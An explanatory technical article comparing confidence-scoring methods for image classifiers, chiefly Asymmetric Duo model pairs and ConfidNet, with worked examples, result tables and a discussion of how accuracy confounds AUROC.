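The last two rows show how this differs from averaging probabilities, as deep ensembles do. A companion with equal logits for all classes leaves the duo's confidence unchanged. An equal average of its probabilities with the large model's would have pulled class 1 down from 0.705 to 0.519. In the last row, the companion gives 82% to class 3, but the confidence in class 1 goes up slightly. The large model had almost ruled out class 3, and between the two serious candidates the companion favours class 1. So the duo's score is not simply a test of whether the two networks agree. It works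 more like multiplying their probabilities:

$$p^{\text{duo}}_k \;\propto\; \bigl(p^{\text{large}}_k\bigr)^a \bigl(p^{\text{comp}}_k\bigr)^b$$

A badly chosen ratio can make the duo less accurate. With equal weights of 0.5, the disagreeing companion in the second row produces the combined logits (1.75, 2.25, 0), and the duo's answer changes to class 2. Equal weights are fine if the two networks are equally reliable, but the companion is usually weaker. When Zhou and colleagues tried equal weights, duos with the smallest companions were clearly less accurate than the large model alone.

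### What the fit does with a useless companion

If $b$ is zero, the companion drops out and only $a$ times the large model's logits remain. This is the large model with ordinary temperature scaling. A $b$ near zero gives nearly the same thing. A companion with nothing to add should therefore do little harm, provided that the fit really gives it a weight near zero. The slope of the NLL with respect to $b$ shows when it will:

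$$\frac{\partial\, \text{NLL}}{\partial b} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\sum_k p_k(x_i)\, z^{\text{comp}}_k(x_i) \;-\; z^{\text{comp}}_{y_i}(x_i)\Bigr)$$

For each photograph, the bracket is the companion's average logit, weighted by the current probabilities, minus its logit for the true class. At the starting values $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the disagreeing companion's average logit is 0.705 × 0.5 + 0.260 × 2.5 + 0.035 × 0, or about 1.0. If the true class is 2, the companion's logit for it is 1.5 above that average and the photograph pushes $b$ up, but if the true class is 1, the logit is 0.5 below the average and the photograph pushes $b$ down.

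Over many photographs like this one, the pushes cancel exactly and $b$ stays at zero if the true classes occur as often as the large model's probabilities predict. $b$ rises only if, when the companion favours class 2, that class is correct more often than the large model's probabilities predict. The fit therefore gives the companion weight only for information that those probabilities lack, however accurate the companion is.

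Any positive $b$ means the companion lowers the NLL on the held-out photographs, and Zhou and colleagues conclude from this that it helps. But a useless companion would get a small positive weight by chance about half the time. A lower NLL also doesn't guarantee a higher AUROC, and weights that suit the held-out photographs may not suit blurred ones or photographs from another camera. The safeguard makes serious harm unlikely when the inputs in use resemble the held-out ones, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement.

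On Caltech 256, the learned weight for the large model was up to seven times the companion's when the companion was very small, and the two weights were closer with larger companions. These ratios are only a rough guide to how much each network contributes, because they depend on the scale of the logits. If you doubled a companion's logits, the fit would halve its weight $b$ and the duo's output would stay the same.

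The weights are also the same for every input, so a companion that is good at telling dog breeds apart but bad at telling vehicles apart gets the same weight for both. Zhou and colleagues suggest weights that adapt to the input as future work.

### Whose answer gets the score?

The combined logits can be used in two ways. The obvious one is to take the class with the largest combined logit as the answer and its softmax probability, computed from the same logits, as the confidence.

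The alternative keeps the large model's answer and uses the combined logits only to score it:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k z^{\text{large}}_k, \qquad c(x) = \frac{e^{z^{\text{duo}}_{\hat{y}}}}{\sum_k e^{z^{\text{duo}}_k}}$$

The two readings differ only when the companion changes the answer. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$, class 1 still ranks first despite the companion's disagreement, so both readings give class 1 with a confidence of 0.584. With equal weights, the combined answer is class 2, also with a confidence of 0.584 by coincidence, while the other reading still gives class 1, with a confidence of 0.354.

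The companion's probability for the large model's answer can take lower values than the companion's highest class probability can. With two classes, the highest probability is always at least 0.5, but the probability of the large model's answer can be 0.1 if the companion strongly favors the other class. Scoring by the probability of the large model's answer puts that answer at the bottom of the ranking, whereas using the highest probability would replace it with the other class at a confidence of 0.9.

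Zhou and colleagues call the version with fixed answers "UQ Only" (UQ is short for uncertainty quantification). It doesn't change any correctness labels, so it can serve as a control for gains that come from better answers. It would also suit an organisation that has already approved a classifier and can't let a second network overrule it. Zhou and colleagues also tried measuring uncertainty by the entropy of the combined probabilities (how spread out they are) and found no meaningful difference in their main results.

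### ConfidNet and the probability of the true class

The natural target for training an error detector is the correctness label, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) instead used the probability that the large model gives to the true class, which is more detailed.

In the example of the husky labeled a wolf, the classifier gave wolf a probability of 0.80 and husky 0.18. The usual confidence score is the highest probability, 0.80, but the true-class probability is 0.18. Using the true-class probability instead lowers the score of every wrong answer (ties aside). It doesn't change the score of a right answer, because the true class is already the top class.

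The true-class probability also comes with two guarantees for a problem with $K$ classes:

- If it is above 1/2, the answer is right. The other classes share less than half the probability, so none of them can be ahead.
- If it is below $1/K$, the answer is wrong. If the true class were in front, all $K$ probabilities would be below $1/K$ and could not add up to one.

Between these limits, right and wrong answers can overlap. A right answer with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 has a true-class probability of 0.40. A wrong answer with probabilities 0.52, 0.45 and 0.03 ranks above it if the true class is the one given 0.45. With two classes the limits coincide, so there is no overlap. With a thousand classes the uncertain range runs from 0.001 to 0.5, but Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap in practice. They suggest that overconfidence is the reason. Overconfidence worsens calibration,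 but it also helps separate right answers from wrong ones on this measure, because a network that is 99% sure of a wrong answer leaves at most 1% for the true class.

The true-class probability is not yet a usable score, because computing it requires knowing the true class. An example that Corbière's thesis uses to criticise entropy also shows this problem. Suppose two photographs both belong to class 1, and a classifier gives them probabilities (0.65, 0.35) and (0.35, 0.65). The first answer is right and the second is wrong, but both have the same entropy. They also have the same maximum probability, 0.65, so the criticism applies equally to plain softmax. Only the label distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one, so a detector has to find a substitute for the label in the photograph itself.

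Training ConfidNet takes four steps:

1. Train the large classifier in the usual way and freeze it.
2. Attach a small network of five layers to the features that the classifier computes just before its final layer. This small network outputs a number between 0 and 1.
3. Run the labelled training photographs through the classifier, look up the probability of each true class, and train the small network to predict it.
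4. Copy the part of the classifier that computes the features (the encoder), and fine-tune this copy together with the small network. The original encoder stays frozen, so the classifier's answers don't change.

Steps 3 and 4 both minimise the average squared error between the detector's output $\hat{c}(x_i)$ and the target:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\hat{c}(x_i) - p^{\text{large}}_{y_i}(x_i)\bigr)^2$$

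The best possible output under this loss is the classifier's average probability for the correct class, taken over photographs that the detector cannot tell apart. Suppose the classifier gives 0.80 to wolf and 0.18 to husky on a group of similar photographs, of which 60% show wolves and 40% huskies. The ideal output is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.18, or 0.55. The chance that "wolf" is right is 0.60, so even a perfect ConfidNet is not quite calibrated. The two numbers get closer as the classifier becomes more confident, and a small discrepancy need not make the ranking worse.

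### What ConfidNet achieved

The 2019 paper reported that ConfidNet beat plain softmax on four image datasets and on road scenes, where the classifier labels every pixel. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, repeated the image experiments and averaged five runs. The AUROC values were:

| Data and classifier | Plain softmax | Monte Carlo dropout | ConfidNet |
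|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, one hidden layer | 0.9728 | 0.9710 | 0.9789 |
| Handwritten digits, small convolutional network | 0.9849 | 0.9853 | 0.9872 |
| House numbers, small convolutional network | 0.9293 | 0.9284 | 0.9315 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes), VGG-16 | 0.9118 | 0.9070 | 0.9205 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes), VGG-16 | 0.8585 | 0.8671 | 0.8717 |

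ConfidNet is slightly ahead in every row. Its largest gain over softmax is 0.013, and its gain on house numbers (0.0022) is not much larger than the typical variation between runs (about 0.0015). The differences are bigger on the team's preferred measure, the area under the precision-recall curve for errors, which is high when the least trusted answers are mostly real mistakes. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 48% to 54%, and on digits with the simplest classifier it rose from 47% to 60%.

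By AURC, where lower is better, Monte Carlo dropout beat ConfidNet on CIFAR-100, with 0.101 against 0.108, since dropout can also correct some answers.

Corbière and colleagues also tested whether training on the true-class probability works better than training on plain right-or-wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, the true-class probability gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 49.9%, against 48.0% for the labels. A loss that directly rewards ranking right answers above wrong ones did worst, at 44.0%. On house numbers, the labels scored only 0.7 points lower than the true-class probability, which is within the variation between runs. They attribute the lower scores to useful differences that correctness labels hide. Answers with true-class probabilities of 0.55 and 0.999 both get the label 1, even though the first was nearly wrong. The extra detail should matter most when mistakes are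 rare.

One variant divides the true-class probability by the maximum probability, so every right answer gets exactly 1 and every wrong one gets less. This separates the two groups perfectly but removes the differences among right answers. The variant did slightly worse than the undivided probability on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on the road scenes, where every pixel is an example and there are many mistakes.

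### The shortage of mistakes

Training a detector requires examples of the large network's mistakes, which it rarely makes on its own training data. The CIFAR-100 classifier got 95.6% of its 45,000 training photographs right but only 66.0% of the 5,000 held-out ones, so it made about 2,000 mistakes on the training set and 1,700 on the held-out set.

The mistakes a network makes on its training photographs may also differ from those it makes on new ones. Once it has fitted a photograph, it tends to give the true class a probability close to 1, even if it would have had difficulty classifying the same photograph had it been new. The detector then learns to give nearly every answer high confidence.

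Training the detector on held-out photographs avoids this problem, but only works if they contain enough mistakes. Corbière and colleagues compared the two options, holding out 10% of the data. On CIFAR-100, using held-out photographs raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 73.6% to 73.8%. On handwritten digits with the simplest classifier, it fell from 60% to 38%. That classifier was right more than 97% of the time, so the 6,000 held-out digits contained fewer than 180 mistakes. Holding out more data would provide more mistakes, but would leave less for training the classifier and make it less accurate. The team listed the number of available errors as a limitation and proposed creating artificial ones, for example by heavily distorting the training images.

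A duo largely avoids this shortage. Its companion is trained to recognise wolves and huskies, so it can learn from every labelled photograph, whether or not the large model classifies that photograph correctly. The large model's mistakes matter only for fitting the two weights, and a few thousand held-out photographs are enough for that. However, the companion never learns which mistakes this particular large model tends to make.

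### Trained detectors against plain softmax

Papers that propose a method tend to test it where it works well. Jaeger and colleagues ran ConfidNet on six datasets alongside two other trained scores, which learn together with the classifier instead of afterwards. DeepGamblers gives the classifier an extra output on which it can place part of its bet when it is unsure. A method by DeVries and Taylor adds a confidence output that controls how much of the true answer gets mixed into the prediction during training. On test images similar to the training images, the AUROC values were:

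| Data | Plain softmax | ConfidNet | DeepGamblers | DeVries and Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife camera traps | 0.891 | 0.708 | 0.802 | 0.819 |
| ImageNet photographs in 13 broad classes | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.926 | 0.910 |
| Tissue slides, tumour or not | 0.892 | 0.956 | 0.926 | 0.837 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | 0.889 | 0.821 | 0.842 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.937 | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.937 |
| House numbers | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.913 | 0.874 |

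The table's results for DeepGamblers and the DeVries and Taylor method support the conclusion of Jaeger and colleagues that no method they tested beat plain softmax overall. ConfidNet's results are more mixed. It matched or beat softmax on five of the six datasets and did far better on tissue slides, but it did very badly on the camera traps.

The reason for that failure is unclear. Jaeger and colleagues trained ConfidNet for only eight passes over the camera-trap data, compared with 220 on the CIFAR photographs, so it may have needed more training. But they trained it for only four passes on the tissue slides, where it did best. The tissue task has just two classes, and with two classes the true-class probability perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. That may have helped, but one dataset isn't enough to confirm it.

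The pattern was the same on images that differed from the training images. ConfidNet's AUROC was 0.736 against 0.712 for softmax on tissue slides from other hospitals, and 0.878 against 0.865 on distorted CIFAR-10 photographs. ConfidNet was again far behind softmax on camera-trap images from new locations, at 0.779 against 0.903.

ConfidNet beat softmax on only three of the six datasets by AURC, the metric Jaeger and colleagues prefer. It lost on CIFAR-100, with an AURC of 0.073 against 0.070 (lower is better), even though its AUROC was higher. The classifiers differed because the team chose whether to train with dropout separately for each score, depending on which worked better. The softmax classifier had 75.1% accuracy and ConfidNet's had 73.3%. They also report plain softmax on a classifier with 73.3% accuracy, where its AURC was 0.077. So ConfidNet was probably the better score for a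 given set of answers, but someone who could choose how to train the classifier would have done slightly better with softmax.

These tests used convolutional networks that were modest even by 2022 standards. The team also tested more accurate vision transformers, but without the trained detectors. The transformer got 98.8% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs right, compared with 94.3% for the convolutional network, so a detector for it would have even fewer mistakes to learn from.

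### Labels, access and cost

ConfidNet comes in a cheap version, which stops after step 3 and reuses the classifier's own features, and a full version with its own copy of the encoder. They differ so much in cost that it makes sense to compare them with the duo separately:

| | Asymmetric Duo | ConfidNet, shared features | ConfidNet, own encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | True classes, some of them held out for the two weights | True classes | True classes |
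| Needed from the large model | Logits, or the probabilities of all classes | Internal features and class probabilities | Weights to copy and class probabilities |
| Added computation per input | The companion's, often 10–20% of the large model's | A few small layers | About as much as the large model |
| If the large model changes | Refit two weights | Retrain the detector | Retrain the detector |

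All three need the true class of each training example. A detector trained on correctness labels would only need someone to mark each answer right or wrong, which can be much easier than naming the right class out of a thousand. A company whose users report wrong answers may already collect such labels. Experiments by Corbière and colleagues suggest that using correctness labels slightly reduces quality.

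When the large model belongs to someone else, a duo can be used if the provider returns a probability for every class. The logarithms of the probabilities can replace the logits, because for each photograph the two differ only by a constant that the softmax cancels. Providers are much less likely to reveal a model's internal features or weights, and without them ConfidNet cannot be used as designed. A separate small network could still learn to predict correctness from the photographs alone, but it would lack the large model's features and have just as few mistakes to learn from.

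ConfidNet without the copied encoder takes almost no computation to run, but how much of the benefit it captures depends on the task. On CIFAR-100, this version reached a precision-recall area of 71.3% in the 2020 experiments, about the same as plain softmax. Adding the copied encoder raised this to 73.6%, so nearly all the gain came from the copy. On handwritten digits with the small convolutional network, softmax reached 36.1%, and ConfidNet reached 44.5% without the copy and 45.5% with it, so most of the gain didn't require the copy.

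The amount of computation a duo uses is easier to choose in advance, because companions come in many sizes. Operation counts are also a reasonable guide to speed. When Zhou and colleagues timed their networks on one graphics processor, the count explained 94% of the variation in speed between single networks and 80% between duos. The rest depends on details such as how well a network's operations run in parallel.

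Zhou and colleagues did not test their duos against a trained detector, so their results don't show which design better separates mistakes from correct answers for the same computation. The closest evidence is from the 2020 experiments, where ConfidNet with its own encoder predicted errors better than an ensemble of two models. Both methods take roughly twice the computation of a single classifier. This result may not apply to duos, because a duo's companion, unlike the second model in an ordinary ensemble, has a different architecture and its own pre-training.

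## How much does a companion help in image classification?

Zhou and colleagues tested duos with four large models on five sets of photographs. Adding a companion, even a tiny one, improved the ranking of answers in nearly every pairing. Accuracy improved reliably only when the companion used at least a tenth as much computation as the large model.

### Four large models and five test sets

Two of the large models, ConvNeXt-Base and EfficientNet-V2-L, are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The other two, SwinV2-Base and CLIP ViT-B, are transformers, which let each part of an image draw on information from other parts. ConvNeXt-Base and SwinV2-Base were pre-trained on ImageNet, EfficientNet-V2-L on a larger version of ImageNet, and CLIP ViT-B on LAION-2B, a very large collection of captioned images from the web.

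The companions come from families such as ResNet, EfficientNet and ShuffleNet, in several sizes each. In the ConvNeXt pair introduced earlier, the companion has 9 million weights and the large model has 89 million, so the companion adds about a tenth to both the memory for storing weights and the computation. Some companions are much weaker than that one, with about 80% of the large model's accuracy.

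| Test set | What it contains | Photographs for fitting the two weights |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 kinds of object | 5% of the test images, about 2,500 |
| ImageNet V2 | A careful repeat of ImageNet with new photographs | None of its own |
| Caltech 256 | 257 categories | About 4,600 |
| iWildCam | Camera-trap photographs in 182 classes | 7,315, from the same cameras as the training images |
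| iWildCam, unseen cameras | The same classes at new locations | None of its own |

The large models and their companions were fine-tuned in the same way. On Caltech 256, for example, the last layer was trained for eight passes over the data and the whole network for 20. Random learning rates were tried, and the run that did best on the held-out images was kept.

All the single models had temperature scaling before the comparison, so a duo can't score better just by correcting the large model's overconfidence. The experiments covered every combination of large model and companion, except those with ConvNeXt-Base in the two iWildCam tests. That leaves 18 combinations of large model and test set, each with many companions.

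### Results by measure

| Measure | Effect of adding a companion | Does the companion's size matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (macro F1 on iWildCam) | Higher | Yes, gains are consistent from a computation ratio of about 0.1 |
| AUROC | Higher in nearly all cases | No clear trend, and gains appear even near a ratio of zero |
| ECE | Little change | No benefit to speak of |
| AURC | Lower, which is better | Gains at all sizes |
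| Coverage at 98% accuracy | Higher | Gains at all sizes |

Macro F1 replaces accuracy on iWildCam because some animals appear far more often than others. The F1 for each class combines precision, the share of photographs given that label that show the animal, and recall, the share of the animal's photographs that get the label. Macro F1 is the average over classes, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one. If 90 of 100 photographs show deer and the rest show two other species, a classifier that always answers "deer" has an accuracy of 90%. Its F1 is 0.95 for deer and zero for the other two, so its macro F1 is only 0.32. The AUROC for correctness still counts every photograph equally, so common animals dominate it.

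The smallest companions did not improve accuracy and occasionally lowered it slightly. This is unsurprising for such weak classifiers, and it is perhaps more notable that they did so little harm.

The May 2025 version of the paper is inconsistent about how often duos have a higher AUROC than the large model. The text says "always", while the caption of the main AUROC plot says in almost all cases. The caption's claim is safer, and it fits the abstract of the published version, in which Zhou and colleagues say that the companion "almost never harms" the large model's performance. A heading in their conference slides claims universal improvement across metrics, which overstates the results because ECE barely changes and the smallest companions don't reliably improve accuracy.

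Zhou and colleagues attribute the flat ECE to temperature scaling, which had already removed most of the miscalibration. Their other probability measures support this. NLL and the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, both improved along with accuracy. Both measures depend on calibration and separation, so if they improve while calibration stays about the same, the probabilities must contain more information about which class is right.

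The coverage results are the easiest to translate into practice. As a made-up example, if a wildlife project has 100,000 photographs to label and wants the automatic labels to be 98% accurate, raising coverage from 60% to 63% would save its staff from labeling 3,000 photographs by hand. The project would have to set its threshold on other photographs, though, so it could end up with less coverage or miss the 98% target.

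### How large are the gains?

The paper presents its results almost entirely as plots, without tables of values. Its headline figure is an improvement of "up to 10-15%" in accuracy, uncertainty and selective classification for 10–20% more computation. This is easy to misread as 10 to 15 percentage points. The summary plot instead shows relative improvement towards a perfect score. For measures where higher is better, that is

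$$\text{relative improvement} = \frac{\text{duo's score} - \text{large model's score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{large model's score}}$$

ConvNeXt-Base has an accuracy of 84.1% on ImageNet, 15.9 points short of perfect. A relative improvement of 10% would close 1.6 of those points and raise accuracy to 85.7%. For a large model with an AUROC of 0.86, the same relative improvement would raise AUROC to 0.874, and one of 15% would raise it to 0.881. If the headline figure uses this scale, the best AUROC gains are probably a few hundredths at most, and typical gains are smaller.

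Whether a gain of that size could be chance depends on the test set. ImageNet has about 47,500 test images after excluding those used to fit the weights, and ConvNeXt-Base gets about 7,500 of them wrong. The standard error of an AUROC is then around 0.002, so a gain of 0.014 is far too large to be chance. Caltech 256 has only about 4,600 test images. A model with 90% accuracy would get about 460 of them wrong, for a standard error of about 0.01. The difference between two scores on the same images can be estimated more precisely than that, but a gain of a few thousandths could still be noise.

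The shading in the summary plot shows the standard deviation across choices of large model and companion, not how much a result would change with different test photographs or another fine-tuning run.

The gains recur across different large models and test sets, which is stronger evidence than the number of successful duos. All the duos built on one large model share the same baseline and test photographs. If that baseline happened to rank its answers unusually badly on those photographs, all of those duos would look better by comparison.

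### What a small weight can do

Duos with the smallest companions were less accurate than the large model alone when the two models had equal weights. The weights fitted on Caltech 256 gave the large model up to seven times the companion's weight. At that ratio, the companion changes the answer only if it scores another class above the large model's choice by more than seven times the large model's gap between those two classes.

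Suppose there are two classes. The large model's logit is higher for the first class by 1, and the companion's is higher for the second by 2.5. With equal weights, the combined prediction would be the second class, but weights of 1 for the large model and 1/7 for the companion leave the first class ahead by 0.64.

But even this small weight changes the confidence. The large model alone gives the first class a probability of 0.73. A companion that disagrees by 2.5 lowers it to 0.66, and one that agrees by 2.5 raises it to 0.80. This would explain why tiny companions improved AUROC without improving accuracy, since they seldom change an answer but can change the confidence ranking of many. The AUROC gains remained when the large model's answers were held fixed.

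Even the smallest companions produce gains, so a companion evidently still contributes when the large model is weighted seven times as heavily. Zhou and colleagues write that the duo acts like a single model when the large model's weight is much greater than the companion's, which is true in the limit.

It is less clear why larger companions didn't raise AUROC further. One possible reason is that a duo's AUROC depends on the duo's own mistakes. A larger companion corrects more of the large model's errors, most easily those where the large model was nearly undecided. Those errors were also the easiest to spot, so the ones that remain may be harder to rank.

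Because the AUROC curve is flat, a companion that uses very little compute is probably a good starting point for a user who only wants better confidence scores. A user who also wants more correct answers would do better with a companion whose ratio is at least 0.1.

### A different confidence score

The main results use the highest class probability as the confidence score. The alternative mentioned earlier, entropy, is

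$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Lower entropy means more confidence, but predictions with the same maximum probability can have different entropies. For example, the entropy of (0.6, 0.4, 0) is 0.67, while that of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) is 0.95. With entropy as the score, AUROC, AURC and coverage at 98% accuracy showed much the same trends as with maximum probability. The companion's benefit therefore seems to come from the combined probabilities, and both scores capture it.

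### Photographs from new cameras

Weights fitted on one set of images may not suit another, as happened with a single multiplier on Ferdous's dark food photographs. ImageNet V2 and the unseen iWildCam cameras test this for duos, since neither set was used to fit the weights.

The duos still improved on their large models in accuracy, uncertainty and selective classification. iWildCam is the harder of the two tests, because vegetation and backgrounds vary a lot between locations and classifiers often do badly at new ones. ImageNet V2 is milder because its creators tried to reproduce the original collection as closely as they could, although models are still less accurate on it than on the original.

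Both tests keep the same classes and use ordinary photographs. They don't show what happens with heavy blur, sensor faults or objects that belong to none of the classes. In those cases both networks might make the same mistake with high confidence, and adding their logits would make the duo even more confident in it.

### Starting from an averaged model

A companion might help less when the large model is better. To test this, the team used a model soup, a single network made by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned networks. A soup takes no more compute to run than one of those networks. Averaging works because networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model keep similar weights, which also makes them a poor ensemble.

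The team fine-tuned ConvNeXt-Base 32 times on Caltech 256 with different training settings. They built the soup greedily, adding networks to the average to improve performance on the held-out images. The final soup contained five of the 32 networks. It beat an ordinary fine-tuned model on accuracy, AURC and coverage at 98% accuracy, and adding a companion improved all three further.

So the companion provides something that averaging similar networks does not. Its weights couldn't have been averaged into the soup anyway, because a network with a different architecture has no matching weights. But the evidence comes from only one architecture and one dataset, and the main soup comparison doesn't include AUROC.

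This experiment also used the same 4,600 held-out photographs to tune the training settings, choose the five networks and fit the duo's weights. The soup may therefore perform slightly better on those photographs than on new ones. If so, the fitted weights would favour the soup a little too much, and the experiment would somewhat underestimate the companion's benefit.

### Other ways to spend the computation

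All these gains are relative to the large model alone. The May 2025 version of the paper reports no results for deep ensembles, the obvious alternative, and acknowledges that they may achieve the same improvements. It argues that duos need much less compute. That is certainly true at a ratio of 0.1, but the experiments don't show how much of an ensemble's benefit a duo provides at that ratio. Akturk and colleagues compare duos with two-member ensembles, but only for language models.

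A slightly larger single network is another option. Zhou and colleagues found a strong correlation between size and accuracy among their networks, so a single model with 10–20% more computation might achieve part of a duo's accuracy gain. However, public libraries may not offer a model of the right size, whereas companions are available at many sizes. *Window Based Early Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) compared larger single models with deep ensembles and found that ensembles were more efficient at high computation budgets and gave more reliable improvements on data unlike the training data. This is some support for spending extra computation on a second network, but it may not apply to duos, because ensembles have members of equal size and the advantage appeared at budgets well above a duo's.

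The same paper proposes running the later networks, which need more computation, only on inputs whose scores fall in a window around the decision threshold, since those networks are unlikely to change the decision for other inputs. If a duo did the same and 30% of photographs fell in the window, a companion with a ratio of 0.11 would add only about 3% to the average computation. But the companion would never run on the photographs on which the large model is very confident, including its most confident mistakes. Those mistakes matter most to an operator who accepts only high-confidence answers, so saving a few percent of the computation may not be worth missing them.

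## Could the gain come merely from extra accuracy?

Adding a companion often changes some answers as well as the confidence scores. AUROC depends on both, so a duo could have a higher AUROC than its large model without better confidence scores. Zhou and colleagues checked for this by keeping the large model's answers and replacing only the scores. AUROC rose by a similar amount, so extra accuracy can't be the whole explanation. It is still unclear whether a better single network would help as much for the same computation.

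### One changed answer can move AUROC either way

The classifier with ten photographs got seven right, and its three mistakes had confidence 0.85, 0.65 and 0.50. Suppose one answer changes but every confidence score stays the same. The effect on AUROC depends on which answer it is:

| Change | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.714 | 0.167 |
| Mistake at 0.85 becomes correct | 80% | 0.875 | 0.058 |
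| Mistake at 0.65 becomes correct | 80% | 0.688 | 0.120 |
| Mistake at 0.50 becomes correct | 80% | 0.500 | 0.157 |
| Correct answer at 0.55 becomes wrong | 60% | 0.833 | 0.189 |

The mistake at 0.85 was the hardest to detect, because only three of the seven correct answers ranked above it. Correcting it produces a correct answer that ranks above both remaining mistakes, so 14 of the 16 remaining pairs are in order. The mistake at 0.50 was the easiest to detect, because every correct answer ranked above it. Correcting it leaves the two harder mistakes and puts a correct answer at the bottom of the ranking, so only 8 of 16 pairs are in order, which is no better than random even though the classifier is more accurate.

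In the last row, the classifier is less accurate, but its AUROC is higher. It used to classify the photograph at 0.55 correctly, with two mistakes ranked above it, but now gets it wrong and ranks it below every correct answer, so the mistake is easy to detect. Jaeger and colleagues warned about this effect, and *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) had already argued that judging methods by AUROC implicitly encourages researchers to make their classifiers less accurate.

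That paper recommends AURC instead, which moves in the right direction in every row of the table. But AURC also improves in all three rows with 80% accuracy, even though no confidence score has changed.

One answer has such a large effect because there are only ten photographs. Still, a duo can correct a substantial share of the mistakes. If a companion raises ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy on ImageNet from 84.1% to 85.7%, a tenth of the mistakes disappear, and AUROC could rise or fall noticeably depending on which mistakes those are.

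### Even ideal confidence depends on accuracy

A real improvement to a classifier changes its confidence scores as well as its accuracy. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell two kinds of signal apart, has a simple model of this change.

Suppose half the photographs show wolves and half show huskies, and the classifier reduces the evidence in each photograph to a single number $x$. This number is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is $d/2$ for wolves and $-d/2$ for huskies. The classifier answers "wolf" if $x$ is positive and "husky" if it is negative, and its confidence is the distance of $x$ from zero. A larger distance $d$ between the two means makes the animals easier to tell apart.

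An answer with confidence $t$ is correct with probability $1/(1+e^{-dt})$, which increases with $t$. Confidence therefore ranks the answers by their chance of being correct, so no other score based on $x$ could have a higher AUROC.

The accuracy is $\Phi(d/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. To get the AUROC, take each possible confidence $t$ of a wrong answer, find the share of correct answers with higher confidence, and average:

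$$\text{AUROC}(d) = \int_0^\infty \underbrace{\frac{\Phi(d/2 - t)}{\Phi(d/2)}}_{\text{correct answers above } t} \;\underbrace{\frac{\varphi(t + d/2)}{\Phi(-d/2)}}_{\text{density of wrong answers at } t} dt$$

Here $\varphi$ is the normal density. Numerical integration gives:

| Distance $d$ | Accuracy | AUROC with ideal confidence | Photographs with confidence below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 | 34% |
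| 2 | 84% | 0.80 | 24% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 | 14% |

AUROC rises from 0.66 to 0.90 even though the classifier makes the best possible use of its evidence in every row. The last column helps to explain this. When the animals are hard to tell apart, many photographs have evidence close to zero, and the classifier is almost guessing. Nothing in the evidence separates the right guesses from the wrong ones, and the classifier makes fewer guesses as the evidence improves.

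On this curve, raising accuracy from 84.1% to 85.7% would raise AUROC by about 0.016, which is roughly the gain from duos, judging by the published plots and summary figures. So a duo's higher AUROC could in principle come from its higher accuracy, even if its confidence reflected the evidence no better than the large model's did.

ImageNet is very different from this model because it has a thousand classes and its photographs vary greatly in difficulty. Galil and colleagues studied 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that accuracy and AUROC were strongly correlated within an architecture family, but the direction depended on the family. Larger and more accurate networks had higher AUROC in DLA, a convolutional family, but AUROC fell as networks grew in XCiT, a transformer family.

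A comparison of 20 language models also shows that accuracy and AUROC can be only loosely related. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, gave every model the same 524 questions and asked two yes-or-no questions about each answer, whether the model would keep it and whether it would bet on it. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate at 95.0%, but its AUROC was only 0.54. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 92.7% accuracy and the highest AUROC, 0.72. DeepSeek-R1 had 85.3% accuracy but an AUROC of 0.03, because it withdrew most of its correct answers and kept mostly wrong ones. These AUROCs are rough, since two yes-or-no questions give only four levels of confidence and therefore many ties, and Gemini 3 Flash made only about 26 mistakes.

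A given gain in accuracy might raise AUROC in one network and lower it in another, so no standard correction can remove the effect of accuracy from AUROC.

### How psychologists separate confidence from ability

Psychologists have the same problem when they compare people. A volunteer with a higher AUROC than another may be a better judge of their own answers, or may just be better at the task.

*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) explains the standard terms. Telling wolves from huskies is the "type 1" task, and judging which of one's own answers are correct is the "type 2" task. A high-confidence answer is a type 2 hit if it is correct and a type 2 false alarm if it is wrong. The type 2 ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate, and the area under it is the AUROC used for correctness prediction.

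This area doesn't depend on whether a person is generally bold or timid, because only the order of the scores matters. It does depend on how good the person is at the type 1 task and on any tendency to favour one of the two answers.

One solution is to adjust the difficulty for each volunteer until everyone is right about equally often, and then compare the areas. Another is to compute meta-$d'$, the distance $d$ at which an ideal observer would produce the person's type 2 curve. Dividing meta-$d'$ by the person's actual distance, $d'$, gives their metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings use all the evidence behind the answers.

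Suppose two people each have a type 2 AUROC of 0.66, one with 69% accuracy and the other with 84%. An ideal observer would reach 0.66 with $d' = 1$, so meta-$d'$ is about 1 for both. The less accurate person has a $d'$ of 1 and an efficiency of 1, so their confidence is as good as it can be. The more accurate person has a $d'$ of 2, so their efficiency is only 0.5 even though their AUROC is the same.

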